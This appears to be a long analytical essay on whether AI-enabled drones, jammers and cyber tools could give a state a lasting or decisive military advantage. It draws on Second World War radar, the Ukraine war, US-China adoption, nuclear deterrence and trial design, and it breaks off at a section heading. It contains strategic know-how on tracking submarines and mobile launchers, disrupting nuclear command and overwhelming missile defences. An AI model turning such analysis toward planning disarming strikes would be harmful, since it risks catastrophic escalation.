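In 1940 German bombers found British cities at night by following radio beams. In the Knickebein system, a pilot heard dots on one side of the beam, dashes on the other and a steady tone in the middle. A second beam crossed the first near the target. British intelligence worked this out from prisoners, captured papers and the receiver of a crashed bomber, and a British aircraft found the beams in June. When the heavy raids on London began in September, British transmitters were already adding false dashes. Germany could field the system almost immediately because it had fitted its bombers with suitable receivers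 before the war. But it revealed the beams months before it most needed them, and by then little of its lead remained.

A more precise system, X-Gerät, guided a specialist unit that marked targets with fires. British engineers built jammers for it but set them to the wrong tone, which the German receivers filtered out. On 14 November 1940 the German unit led the raid that destroyed the centre of Coventry. Equipment from a bomber that had come down on the Dorset coast a week earlier revealed the mistake, and the engineers corrected the jammers. By early 1941 the British were also disrupting a third system, Y-Gerät. Each German lead lasted months at most, which was not long enough to force Britain out of the war.

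Britain dropped metal-coated strips over Hamburg in July 1943. It could have used them in 1942 but held them back for over a year, mainly because it feared that Germany would copy them, which was easy to do. German scientists had tested the same idea and kept it secret for the same reason.

Britain lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5 per cent, on the first night over Hamburg. In March 1944, after Germany had changed its tactics and radars, Britain lost 95 of 795, or 12 per cent, over Nuremberg, though moonlight and a long straight route also helped the defenders. Germany's new airborne radar kept much of its value until July 1944, when a night fighter carrying it landed in England by mistake. British engineers examined the radar and had countermeasures in use within weeks.

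#### Imitation and different solutions in Ukraine

Russia bought Shahed long-range attack drones from Iran, then began mass-producing them at home, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukrainian civilians face new threat from Russia’s upgraded jet drones*. Defence24's *Race for the skies* reports that Russia made about 2,800 in 2023 and was making 5,800 a month by 2026. Because Iran was a willing supplier, this is better evidence of how fast a large state can expand production than of how fast it can copy an enemy's secrets.

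Russia's attempt to match Delta, Ukraine's orchestration software, is a better test of imitation, and it has gone more slowly. Delta is ten years old, and Russia is still building its official equivalent, Svod. However, the CSIS paper by Bondar and Mande also describes Glaz/Groza, a set of Russian tools that civilians developed in response to demand from the front and that Russian drone units already use. Russia did not have to wait for a full copy of Delta to get software that did enough of the same work.

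The fibre-optic drone is the clearest alternative, because it defeats jamming without any AI, and better radios are another. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes cheap Ukrainian control links, built from civilian technology, that switch channels when the enemy jams them and have proved remarkably resistant.

Some countermeasures use no electronics. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* reports that the Russian army began moving troops and supplies with donkeys and horses as drones with AI became good at finding vehicles. Ukrainian troops have used handcarts. Animals and handcarts are much worse than trucks, so the drones still make it harder to move troops and supplies.

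A rival needs only one of these three routes to work. If each independently had a 50% chance of succeeding within six months, the lead would have only a one-in-eight chance of lasting that long.

### How long the cycle takes now

The most common estimate of the countermeasure cycle in Ukraine is six weeks. A French parliamentary committee gave this as the average time to develop a countermeasure, according to CityNews' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026). CSIS reports that Nick Reynolds of RUSI also spoke of a six-week learning cycle. The two figures may come from the same source. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American research organisation CNA, found a wider range of two weeks to three months, according to the think tank CEPA.

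These estimates probably reflect many small changes and few large ones. Ukraine built a network that detected Russian drones by their sound so that machine-gun crews could shoot them down. Russia then flew the drones 400 metres higher, out of the guns' reach, which required no new equipment. Countering new aircraft and new kinds of air defence takes much longer.

| New capability | Answer | Time to the answer |
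|---|---|---|
| New battlefield technology in general | Any countermeasure | Six weeks on average |
| New drones and defences against them | The other side's next version | Two weeks to three months |
| Russia's propeller-driven Shahed drones, from 2022 | Cheap interceptor drones | About two years before Ukraine held a competition to develop them |
| Russia's jet-powered drones, in large numbers from summer 2026 | Faster interceptors and other defences | Still only partial after about six months |

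Russia's jet drones are the best recent example of a lead that has lasted longer than six weeks. Ukraine had learned to stop around 90 per cent of the propeller-driven models, which fly at less than 200 kilometres an hour. Russia had already tried protecting its drones from interceptors with rear-view cameras and jammers, according to Euromaidan Press's *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. It then turned to faster drones. Launches of drones that fly at 240 to 500 kilometres an hour rose from about 450 in June to 2,850 in August, according to Outlook India's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine’s Air-Defence Gap*, which relays Reuters. In a Ukrainian test in July, several new interceptors became hard to control at high speed, and others crashed.

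Muchitsch (2026) writes in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* that Ukraine's interception rate for jet drones has since risen from 50–60 per cent to 77.4 per cent. The true improvement may be smaller, because the higher figure probably includes slower models. It comes from a weekly military report that counts almost 1,600 Shaheds stopped, while Russia was thought to be making only about 700 jet drones a week.

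An attacker can also get more drones through an improved defence by launching more of them. If Ukraine stopped 55 per cent of the 450 fast drones in June, about 200 got through. Even if it stopped 77.4 per cent of the 2,850 in August, about 640 would have got through.

The overall lead in drones has shifted more slowly than the lead in individual techniques. In 2025 Russia adapted its drones to attack Ukrainian supply routes farther behind the front, which probably helped its troops advance. By May 2026 Ukraine had regained the overall advantage, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), and Russia's gains on the ground had fallen almost to zero. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* attributes this partly to longer-range drones and greater autonomy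 against jamming. The jet drones appeared after that. Such leads seem to last between a few months and a year, and neither army has yet turned one into victory.

Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at RUSI, states the general rule in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*: "Any advantage you get is temporary." The rule comes from a war in which both armies have learned to adapt over years of fighting. A country that has been at peace for decades might take much longer to respond to its first surprise.

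### Reasons a lead in AI might last longer

Four features of software could make a lead in AI more durable than one in radar or aircraft.

A rival that captures a drone can measure its frame and buy the same camera, but it may be unable to read the encrypted software that recognises targets. In 1944, by contrast, the British learned most of what they needed from one captured radar.

But a rival can often defeat software without reading it. The Ukrainian unit in the Kyiv Independent's article learned from observation how certain Russian drones react to jamming, and it uses that reaction to keep them circling until they run out of fuel. Interceptors can shoot down a V2U whatever code it runs. Encryption also protects a particular program much better than it protects the general capability, because a rival can write its own version. At least six Ukrainian companies have built terminal guidance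 that passed the government's test, so a great power should be able to do the same.

Every attack produces video that developers can use to train the next version of the software, so the army with more combat experience, which a newcomer cannot buy, should have better software.

A lead in battlefield data may not last, because the data goes out of date as the enemy changes its vehicles, camouflage and decoys. Suppose recordings lose half their value every three months. An army that has collected them for many years then has a useful stock that no longer grows, because old recordings lose value as fast as new ones arrive. A newcomer that collects at the same rate will have a stock 94 per cent as useful after one year. If recordings lose value more slowly, as images of terrain or of tank types might, the first army's advantage lasts longer. The data also has to come from the enemy the army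 expects to fight, and neither the United States nor China has wartime recordings of the other's forces.

A developer can send new software to thousands of drones in a day, whereas fielding new aircraft takes years. The leader can therefore field an advance sooner and has longer to use it before a rival counters or copies it.

The rival can update its own drones just as fast. If every drone runs the same program, a single trick may also work against the whole fleet. Some improvements need a new camera or chip, not just a software update. Janis Kazocins, a former Latvian national security adviser, warned in the CityNews report against buying Ukraine's best drones now and storing them for a future war, and recommended buying a service that keeps developing instead.

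AI can help engineers analyse captured equipment, write software and plan tests faster. One project in the Pentagon's AI strategy aims to turn intelligence into weapons more quickly, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*.

If AI speeds up both sides equally, the window gets shorter. Halving both times in the first example means the leader completes wide fielding in two weeks and the rival has a counter in six, which leaves a window of one month instead of two. The leader can gain at most one month by fielding faster, because fielding took only a month originally, while the rival can save up to three. AI also speeds up only part of the work. If a six-week cycle consists of two weeks each for collecting data, writing software, and testing and distributing it, cutting the writing to a day still leaves more than four weeks.

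A series of leads makes a stronger case than a single lead. If each improvement gives the leader two useful months and a new one arrives every three months, the leader is ahead two-thirds of the time. If a new one arrives every two months or sooner, the rival never catches up, even though it eventually counters each improvement. The Pentagon officials in charge of drones seem to want something like this. They hope to gain a "generational advantage" by adapting faster than adversaries, using America's lead in what they call "super intelligence" and its experienced sergeants, according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*.

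A series of leads is possible in principle, but only if every improvement needs a separate countermeasure. A general defence, such as a cheap interceptor, can work against many versions of a drone. The rival will also make its own improvements. The Ukrainian and Russian armies have probably adapted faster than any others in recent years, and neither has kept a lasting lead over the other.

### The United States and China as adopters

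#### Models, chips and factories

American companies make the best general-purpose models, and the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. These advantages should help most with cyber operations, planning and engineering. They matter less on drones, where small models run on cheap chips that China can make itself.

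The Pentagon also cannot assume it may use every American model as it likes. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* describes a dispute over Anthropic's limits on the military use of Claude. The Pentagon responded by designating some domestic AI companies as supply-chain risks.

China has the advantage in manufacturing. Wang and colleagues refer to its dominance of the global drone market and expect its military to draw on commercial progress in drones, self-driving vehicles and automated warehouses. Chinese factories also make most of the world's lithium batteries and rare-earth magnets, which electric drones need. The American Replicator programme, which began in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones, ran into unreliable hardware and supply bottlenecks, according to The Cipher Brief.

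If the United States invents a better drone but needs a year to build enough of them, and China can copy the main idea and mass-produce it in six months, China will have enough drones first and the United States will have no time to use its lead. The US position is better for improvements that can be added to existing equipment as software.

#### American procurement and DAWG

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that this year's operations exposed the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys new technology. It also criticises the slow and incomplete use of lessons from modern battlefields in training and doctrine.

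Command software is fragmented, so an improvement to one system does not immediately reach the whole force. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven the core of its effort to connect all the services, but the Army, Navy and Air Force are each still building their own systems, according to CSIS. Drone makers also supply separate software for their own products.

The Pentagon's main answer was the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which absorbed Replicator. The group's request of $53.6 billion for fiscal year 2027 is about 237 times what it received the year before, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. Some reports put the request at $54.6 billion. The group would have up to five years to spend the money, so its spending could average less than $11 billion a year.

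Congress may not provide most of the money requested for DAWG. The $53.6 billion is part of a separate $350 billion package that needs its own legislation, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a package of that size is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026). The Senate's regular defence bill offers DAWG an additional $3 billion, spread across the services, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. That is less than 6 per cent of the request, but about 13 times the previous year's budget.

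In October 2026 an official said that a new task force within US Special Operations Command was absorbing DAWG, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. Two weeks earlier Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a larger Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The president can create the command without a new law, but some of the buying powers Hegseth wants may require one, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill proposes a similar command with more limited powers.

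The year between Hegseth's announcement and the target date is long enough for almost nine six-week cycles in Ukraine. The comparison is a little unfair, because building a command is harder than changing a drone's software, and units can keep experimenting in the meantime. But if the American lead depends on fast adaptation, the United States does not have that lead yet.

#### Shortcomings that Chinese military authors name

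China's military has been reorganising as well. In 2024 it created an Information Support Force to run its networks, and in 2025 it gave that force its own university. But the RAND review by Wang and colleagues suggests that it is a long way from the "generational gap" that Fu Wanjuan hopes to create. The military's own authors describe four main problems:

- Real-world data is scarce and poorly integrated, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat.
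- Algorithms are not yet good enough to perform well with so little data. Researchers propose simulated data and methods that learn from small samples.
- Officers know too little about AI. The military already had a list of "five incapables", which includes difficulty in judging a situation and in making decisions independently.
- AI creates new vulnerabilities. The authors worry about hidden backdoors, false data from the enemy, attacks on computing centres and power plants, and "information cocoons" that hide alternatives from a commander.

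These admissions deserve more weight than official boasts because military authors have little reason to invent weaknesses, though they have some reason to stress problems that their own research would solve. The reviewed articles only go up to July 2025, so China may have made progress since then.

Wang and colleagues found reports of Chinese units using AI in logistics, education and training. They found only concepts for faster kill chains and cooperating groups of drones, with no sign of use. This could mean the systems do not exist or that China keeps them secret. China has not fought a large war since 1979, so the data it lacks will be hard to get in peacetime, except through exercises. The United States has more recent combat experience, but mostly against much weaker enemies.

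On this comparison, neither country has a clear advantage in adoption. The United States leads in models and experience, China leads in production, and both have trouble changing their organisations.

### Whether adoption matters more than invention

Many analysts think the country that benefits most from a military technology is the one that best organises itself to use it, which may not be its inventor. Black (2026) argues in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* that AI's effect on the balance of power will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as technology. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth made a similar point when announcing the new command, saying that the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system that maximises "the ability to adapt" more than for any type of drone.

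The aircraft carrier is a historical example of rivals overtaking an early leader. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flat deck in 1918, but by 1941 Japan and the United States were ahead in carrier warfare. Britain could afford to develop carriers, but the way it organised its forces held it back. The Royal Air Force controlled British naval aircraft for most of the years between the wars and gave them low priority, while the American and Japanese navies ran their own air arms and worked out how to launch large attacks from several carriers.

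On this view, inventions spread more easily than habits. A rival can buy or copy a drone, but using it well may require new units, new career paths and commanders who trust junior soldiers with decisions. Officers whose status depends on tanks or fighter aircraft have reasons to resist these changes. An organisational lead could therefore last longer than a technical one, which would support premise 3. But it would also be slow to build, so it is unlikely to produce the sudden leap that Katzke and Futerman describe.

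The atomic bomb is the best counterexample. No army could have made up for the lack of one by training its officers better. The United States could deliver the bomb with modified versions of a bomber it already had, so it needed little reorganisation. Rivals had no technical counter to the explosion and no other weapon that did the same job. The Soviet Union could only copy the bomb, which took four years even with the help of spies, partly because it had to find uranium and build an industry to process it.

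Today's drones and jammers are much more like the aircraft carrier than the bomb. Their parts are sold worldwide, several kinds of defence work against them, and their results depend heavily on the people who use them. An AI far beyond human ability might be more like the bomb if it could produce weapons with no available counter and a rival lacked the chips to build a similar AI. Premise 3 is therefore weak for the systems now in service, and the best case for it depends on a technology that nobody has yet fielded.

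## Whether the advantage would hold against a nuclear-armed rival

Premise 4 is that if better drones, jammers and cyber tools win a campaign before the rival can respond, the advantage holds even when the rival has nuclear weapons.

### What a losing state can still threaten

A second-strike force is the part of a nuclear arsenal that would survive an enemy's attack and could devastate the attacker. The United States keeps nuclear weapons in hardened silos, on submarines and on bombers. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that drive between hiding places.

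Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's army to be able to threaten the country behind it with destruction. Nuclear missiles can fly over an army, so a state that has them can lose its tanks, ships and drones and still destroy its enemy's largest cities within an hour. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. North Korea has 7 per cent of the United States' population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

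Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. Nuclear weapons turn it into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Roughly, a government will accept a risk of up to

r = V / D

where V is what it thinks the disputed prize is worth and D is the damage it expects from a nuclear war. Suppose both sides put the damage at 100, but one values the prize at 5 and the other at 2. The first will accept a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war and the second only 2 per cent. The second should back down first, even if it has much better drones.

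Conventional strength still matters in a nuclear crisis, because the side that is losing on the battlefield has to take the next step that raises the risk of nuclear war, and its enemy may doubt that it will.

### A limited war over Taiwan

Drones and jammers could still achieve a great deal. In a war over Taiwan, American and Taiwanese drones might sink enough of a Chinese invasion fleet to prevent a landing. Or China might use AI-assisted targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of the war. Fearon takes this possibility seriously, but he guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers must expose themselves as they advance.

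Either result could settle who governs Taiwan, an island of 23 million people. But the loser would keep most or all of its nuclear missile silos, missile trucks and submarines, so the winner could not then invade its mainland or choose its government. That falls short of a decisive advantage over China or the United States as a whole.

Even the limited victory might be unsafe, because China's government regards Taiwan as its own territory and may care about it more than the US government does. Fearon lists Taiwan with Berlin, Cuba and Kashmir as examples of disputes that could bring nuclear powers close to nuclear war.

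Small drones can also damage nuclear forces directly. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and hit bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons, at several airfields. But Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles.

### How many warheads have to get through

An attacker can gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it can weaken that power's retaliation. It could destroy the weapons before launch, block the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

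Any of these would have to work almost perfectly on its own. If 100 warheads survive the first strike and a missile defence stops 95 per cent of them, five get through, and each could devastate a city. If the defence has the same chance p of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all n warheads is pⁿ.

| Surviving warheads | Chance of stopping each | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
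|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

People who expect AI to break deterrence therefore usually combine the three methods. If the first strike leaves only 10 warheads, the defence can be much less accurate and still achieve the same result. In practice the chances of intercepting each warhead are not independent, since one new type of decoy could get many warheads past the defence.

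### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

An attacker has to locate every missile submarine on patrol at about the same time. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If one with that many escaped, a defence that stopped 95 per cent of its warheads would still let ten through.

Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so radar cannot detect a submerged hull directly and navies mostly listen for submarines. Listening is difficult because the oceans are noisy and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can sometimes detect a submarine's wake on the surface.

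In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to locate even the quietest submarines now in service. He also imagines millions of mouse-sized drones sneaking into a rival's territory to sabotage its nuclear forces. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) makes a more detailed case. He proposes using large groups of satellites to search the oceans with radar and lasers, and underwater drones to follow any submarines found. He accepts that the satellites could reveal a submarine only temporarily and that the lasers would need clear weather.

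The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines is a partial precedent. The submarines were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, and for part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s the Navy was good at tracking them. According to Winter-Levy, its tracking was never good enough to make a disarming strike possible. A defender today can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and keep its real submarines in protected waters near home.

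Mobile launchers are probably an easier problem for AI. The United States has far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China displays its launchers in parades. But the attacker needs a recent position for each launcher. If satellites lose sight of a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of about 310 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour the area is four times as large, though roads and terrain reduce both areas.

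AI can shrink that area by predicting where a truck is likely to go. The defender can enlarge it again without advanced AI by driving faster, covering roads with netting or building decoy trucks. The defender can also use AI to plan deception, as armies might in a conventional war. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist's view that such a "fog of war machine" could help nuclear deterrence survive.

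### Disrupting warning and command

An attacker can disable a command network only temporarily, so it has to block every launch order until it has destroyed the weapons. The American network consists of more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground.

Even disabling every headquarters might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

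An attacker must also deal with launch on warning, the policy of firing as soon as sensors detect incoming missiles. Land-based missiles take roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale points out that missiles fired from submarines on low paths could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. He thinks that outright hacking of warning systems is unlikely, but that AI could find software flaws that would let an attacker confuse or delay them.

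Winter-Levy considers cyber attacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. He said this before Claude Mythos Preview and the two Astra models showed how well AI can break into protected networks, so the danger may now deserve more weight. But nuclear command systems are probably among a state's best-protected networks, and a defender who found an intruder there might think a nuclear attack was about to begin.

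### Intercepting missiles

A missile defence has less than half an hour to detect, track and hit objects that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, often among decoys. Aschenbrenner cites a 2024 Iranian attack on Israel, in which he says the defenders stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles. The remaining three would be a small loss if they carried ordinary explosives, but a catastrophe if they were nuclear. He also expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

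Pimpale bases his case on cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the rival can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI brought the interceptor's price down to $100,000, the defender would have the cost advantage instead. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s.

However, the example depends on a hundredfold reduction in the interceptor's cost. A tenfold reduction would only bring it down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and cheap decoys could then make attacking cheaper than defending again.

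Even a tenfold cost reduction looks difficult on Pimpale's figures. At two rocket companies he examined, the direct cost of products and services made up 31 to 51 per cent of spending. If AI made all research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold reduction, direct costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects some of this fall, because direct costs include engineers' work and overpriced components.

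A rival can also avoid missile defences altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel thousands of kilometres. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs.

### How sure an attacker has to be

A country can test a missile against a dummy silo, but it cannot rehearse a full disarming strike, such as one against all of China's launchers and submarines at once. If a plan has ten independent tasks, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, there is nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one fails. Fearon expects such a strike to involve thousands of uncertain steps.

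Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who appeared on the podcast with Winter-Levy, asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons.

Some strategists think an attacker can benefit from destroying only part of an enemy's arsenal. They favour damage limitation, which means reducing the number of warheads the enemy could land. This has long been American policy, and its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If AI reduced the less committed state's expected damage from 100 to 30 in the auction described earlier, that state would accept a risk of nearly 7 per cent instead of 2, more than the 5 per cent its rival would accept. Most academic specialists reply that even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal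 would do intolerable damage.

Winter-Levy says the amount of damage a country will accept is a political question that technology cannot settle. Partial protection is easier to achieve than a disarming strike and could change who backs down in a crisis, but the leading country could still lose cities.

Very rapid progress in AI could make the advantage more likely to hold. A rival can see satellites and missile defences being built and has years to respond. Winter-Levy notes that the rival might not notice if AI suddenly let the United States learn much more from intelligence it already collects. He and Lalwani think governments should take that possibility seriously, though the attacker would still need time to test its methods and plan the strike.

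Today's drones and jammers fall far short of what premise 4 requires. The case for that premise depends on much more capable AI and on a rival that fails to adapt.

### Whether a rival would strike first

A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to act while it still has one. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect rivals to consider attacking an American superintelligence project. They suggest that China or Russia might use conventional weapons or hacking against the data centres and chip factories the project needs, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. In their view, a country can avoid this danger only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, do not know about the project or believe they can still win the race.

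*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a similar prediction but argues that this could bring stability. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to a monopoly on superintelligence, so none would attempt one. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling an AI's training to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction".

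The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr rejects the idea in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to attack, because there is no obvious threshold and intelligence on the other's progress would be unreliable. He also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so no single moment would bring total dominance.

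Barnett and Scher (2025) worry in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that such a balance would be stable only while each side could see and sabotage the other's projects. Both sides can probably do this now, because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, but that could change.

Other critics, including Peter Wildeford, doubt that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers) that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. That makes espionage and minor sabotage plausible, but it is weaker evidence that a government would bomb another great power's data centres.

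Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. A government could start a war to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. But he also thinks China might prefer to let the United States lead, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Mazarr finds no sign that Chinese experts currently expect a sudden strategic defeat.

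A frightened state might also turn to its nuclear weapons. Government Executive (2018) reported that participants in RAND workshops had concluded that even a modest improvement in AI's ability to find a state's nuclear weapons could lead that state to build more of them or consider using them first. Less extreme reactions also carry risks. A state that fears for its command network might let lower-ranking officers launch missiles, which would help preserve its deterrent but make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

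## What evidence would test the claims

Much of the public evidence on the four premises comes from companies that sell the systems, governments that buy them and armies that use them, all of which have a stake in the answer. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Europe study commissioned by the British government, found "deep uncertainty" about the effects of military AI and advised revising priorities as the evidence improves. Some kinds of evidence would reduce this uncertainty much more than others.

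### What each kind of evidence can show

An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a company whose drone resists jamming has a 95 per cent chance of announcing a successful demonstration. A company whose drone does not might still have an 85 per cent chance, because it can choose an easy day and leave out the failures. Someone who gave the drone a 50 per cent chance of resisting jamming should raise that to only about 53 per cent after the announcement. A good trial might give a positive result 90 per cent of the time if the drone resists jamming and 10 per cent if it doesn't. A positive result should raise the same 50 per cent estimate to 90 per cent.

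The table ranks seven kinds of evidence by how much they can show about the argument as a whole, starting with the weakest.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | False inference it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Company demonstration | The system can work at least once | It usually works |
| Simulation | What would happen if the enemy behaved as programmed | The real enemy will behave that way |
| Laboratory test with real equipment | The software can run real radios and sensors | It will work outdoors, in bad weather and among many other signals |
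| Open-air range | How well the system works at real distances against known threats | It will work as well against unknown ones |
| Exercise against an opponent free to adapt | Whether the advantage survives a few countermeasures | A rival state with more time and money could do no better |
| Combat records | How well the system works against a real enemy | AI caused the result, or another enemy would suffer the same |
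| Campaign outcome | Whether one side got what it wanted | The winner's technology was the reason |

The later kinds of evidence are more realistic, but they make it harder to isolate the software's effect. Testers on a range can repeat the same attack with the software switched off, which is impossible in a war. The outcome of a campaign is therefore the most relevant evidence for premise 2 but poor evidence for premise 1.

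A success in combat is also easy to overinterpret. In June 2025 the US Air Force dropped 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, the Pentagon's test office found that the bombs guided accurately and "functioned as intended". This is strong evidence about the bombs but not about whether the raid achieved its purpose, and eight months later the United States was at war with Iran, partly over the same nuclear programme.

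Records of every mission, including the failures, would be much better evidence than a list of successes. In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande recommend systematic analysis after each mission, so that commanders learn where an autonomous system fails before they give it more freedom.

### Why small trials settle little

Suppose a drone hits its target in 15 of 20 launches. The observed success rate is 75 per cent, but luck has a large effect on so few launches. If the true rate is r, the observed rate in n launches will fall within

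1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

of r about 95 per cent of the time. A true rate is compatible with the result, in the usual statistical sense, if the observed rate lies within that distance of it. For 15 hits in 20, the compatible rates run from about 53 to 89 per cent. A drone that misses nearly half the time could produce this result, and so could one that misses one time in nine.

| Result | Compatible true rates |
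|---|---|
| 4 hits in 4 launches | 51–100% |
| 15 in 20 | 53–89% |
| 75 in 100 | 66–82% |
| 300 in 400 | 71–79% |

Halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many launches. Even a perfect score can be misleading in a small test. Software from the American company Anduril that directs weapons against drones scored four kills out of four in a US Army test, according to NextGenDefense. A system that works only half the time would get the same score in one such test out of 16.

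Comparisons need even more launches. If drones with terminal guidance hit 15 times in 20 and drones without it hit 8 times in 20, the observed gain is 35 percentage points, but the true gain could be anywhere from about 4 to about 58. Such a trial would suggest that the software helps, but an army could not tell whether the gain was large enough to justify reorganising around the software.

These calculations also assume the launches are independent. Twenty launches by one crew on a calm afternoon provide less information than twenty by ten crews in different weather.

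### A fair trial of jam-resistant drones

A fair trial would compare flights with autonomy on and off, both with and without jamming. The same crews would fly in all four conditions against the same kinds of targets, and a computer would randomly assign each launch to a condition. This would keep differences in crews and weather from looking like effects of the software.

The organisers would count every launch, including drones that crashed on take-off or never found the target. The higher of the Ukrainian success rates from CSIS may exclude such launches. The organisers would also define success before the first launch, for example as an impact that would stop the vehicle. The judges inspecting the targets should not know whether the software was on.

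The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

| | Jamming off | Jamming on |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy off | 60% | 15% |
| Autonomy on | 75% | 60% |

Autonomy raises the success rate by 45 points under jamming. It also raises it by 15 points without jamming, perhaps because the software handles hills or video delays better, so only the remaining 30 points come from resistance to jamming. If the trial were run only under jamming, all 45 points would appear to come from jam resistance.

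With 20 launches in each condition, the estimate of 30 points would be uncertain by about 39 points either way, too much to be useful. With 100 in each, which takes 400 drones, the uncertainty falls to about 17 points. The Pentagon was paying $5,000 for a small attack drone this spring, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). At that price the drones would cost $2 million, less than 0.2 per cent of what the Pentagon plans to spend on Drone Dominance, its competition to find and buy cheap attack drones.

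The trial would be more useful if it included a group of fibre-optic drones, the main alternative to terminal guidance, and an opposing team that wants to win. The team should be free to move its jammers, put out decoys and try new tactics each day, so that the trial measures how long the advantage lasts as well as how big it is.

### The equivalent test for cognitive electronic warfare

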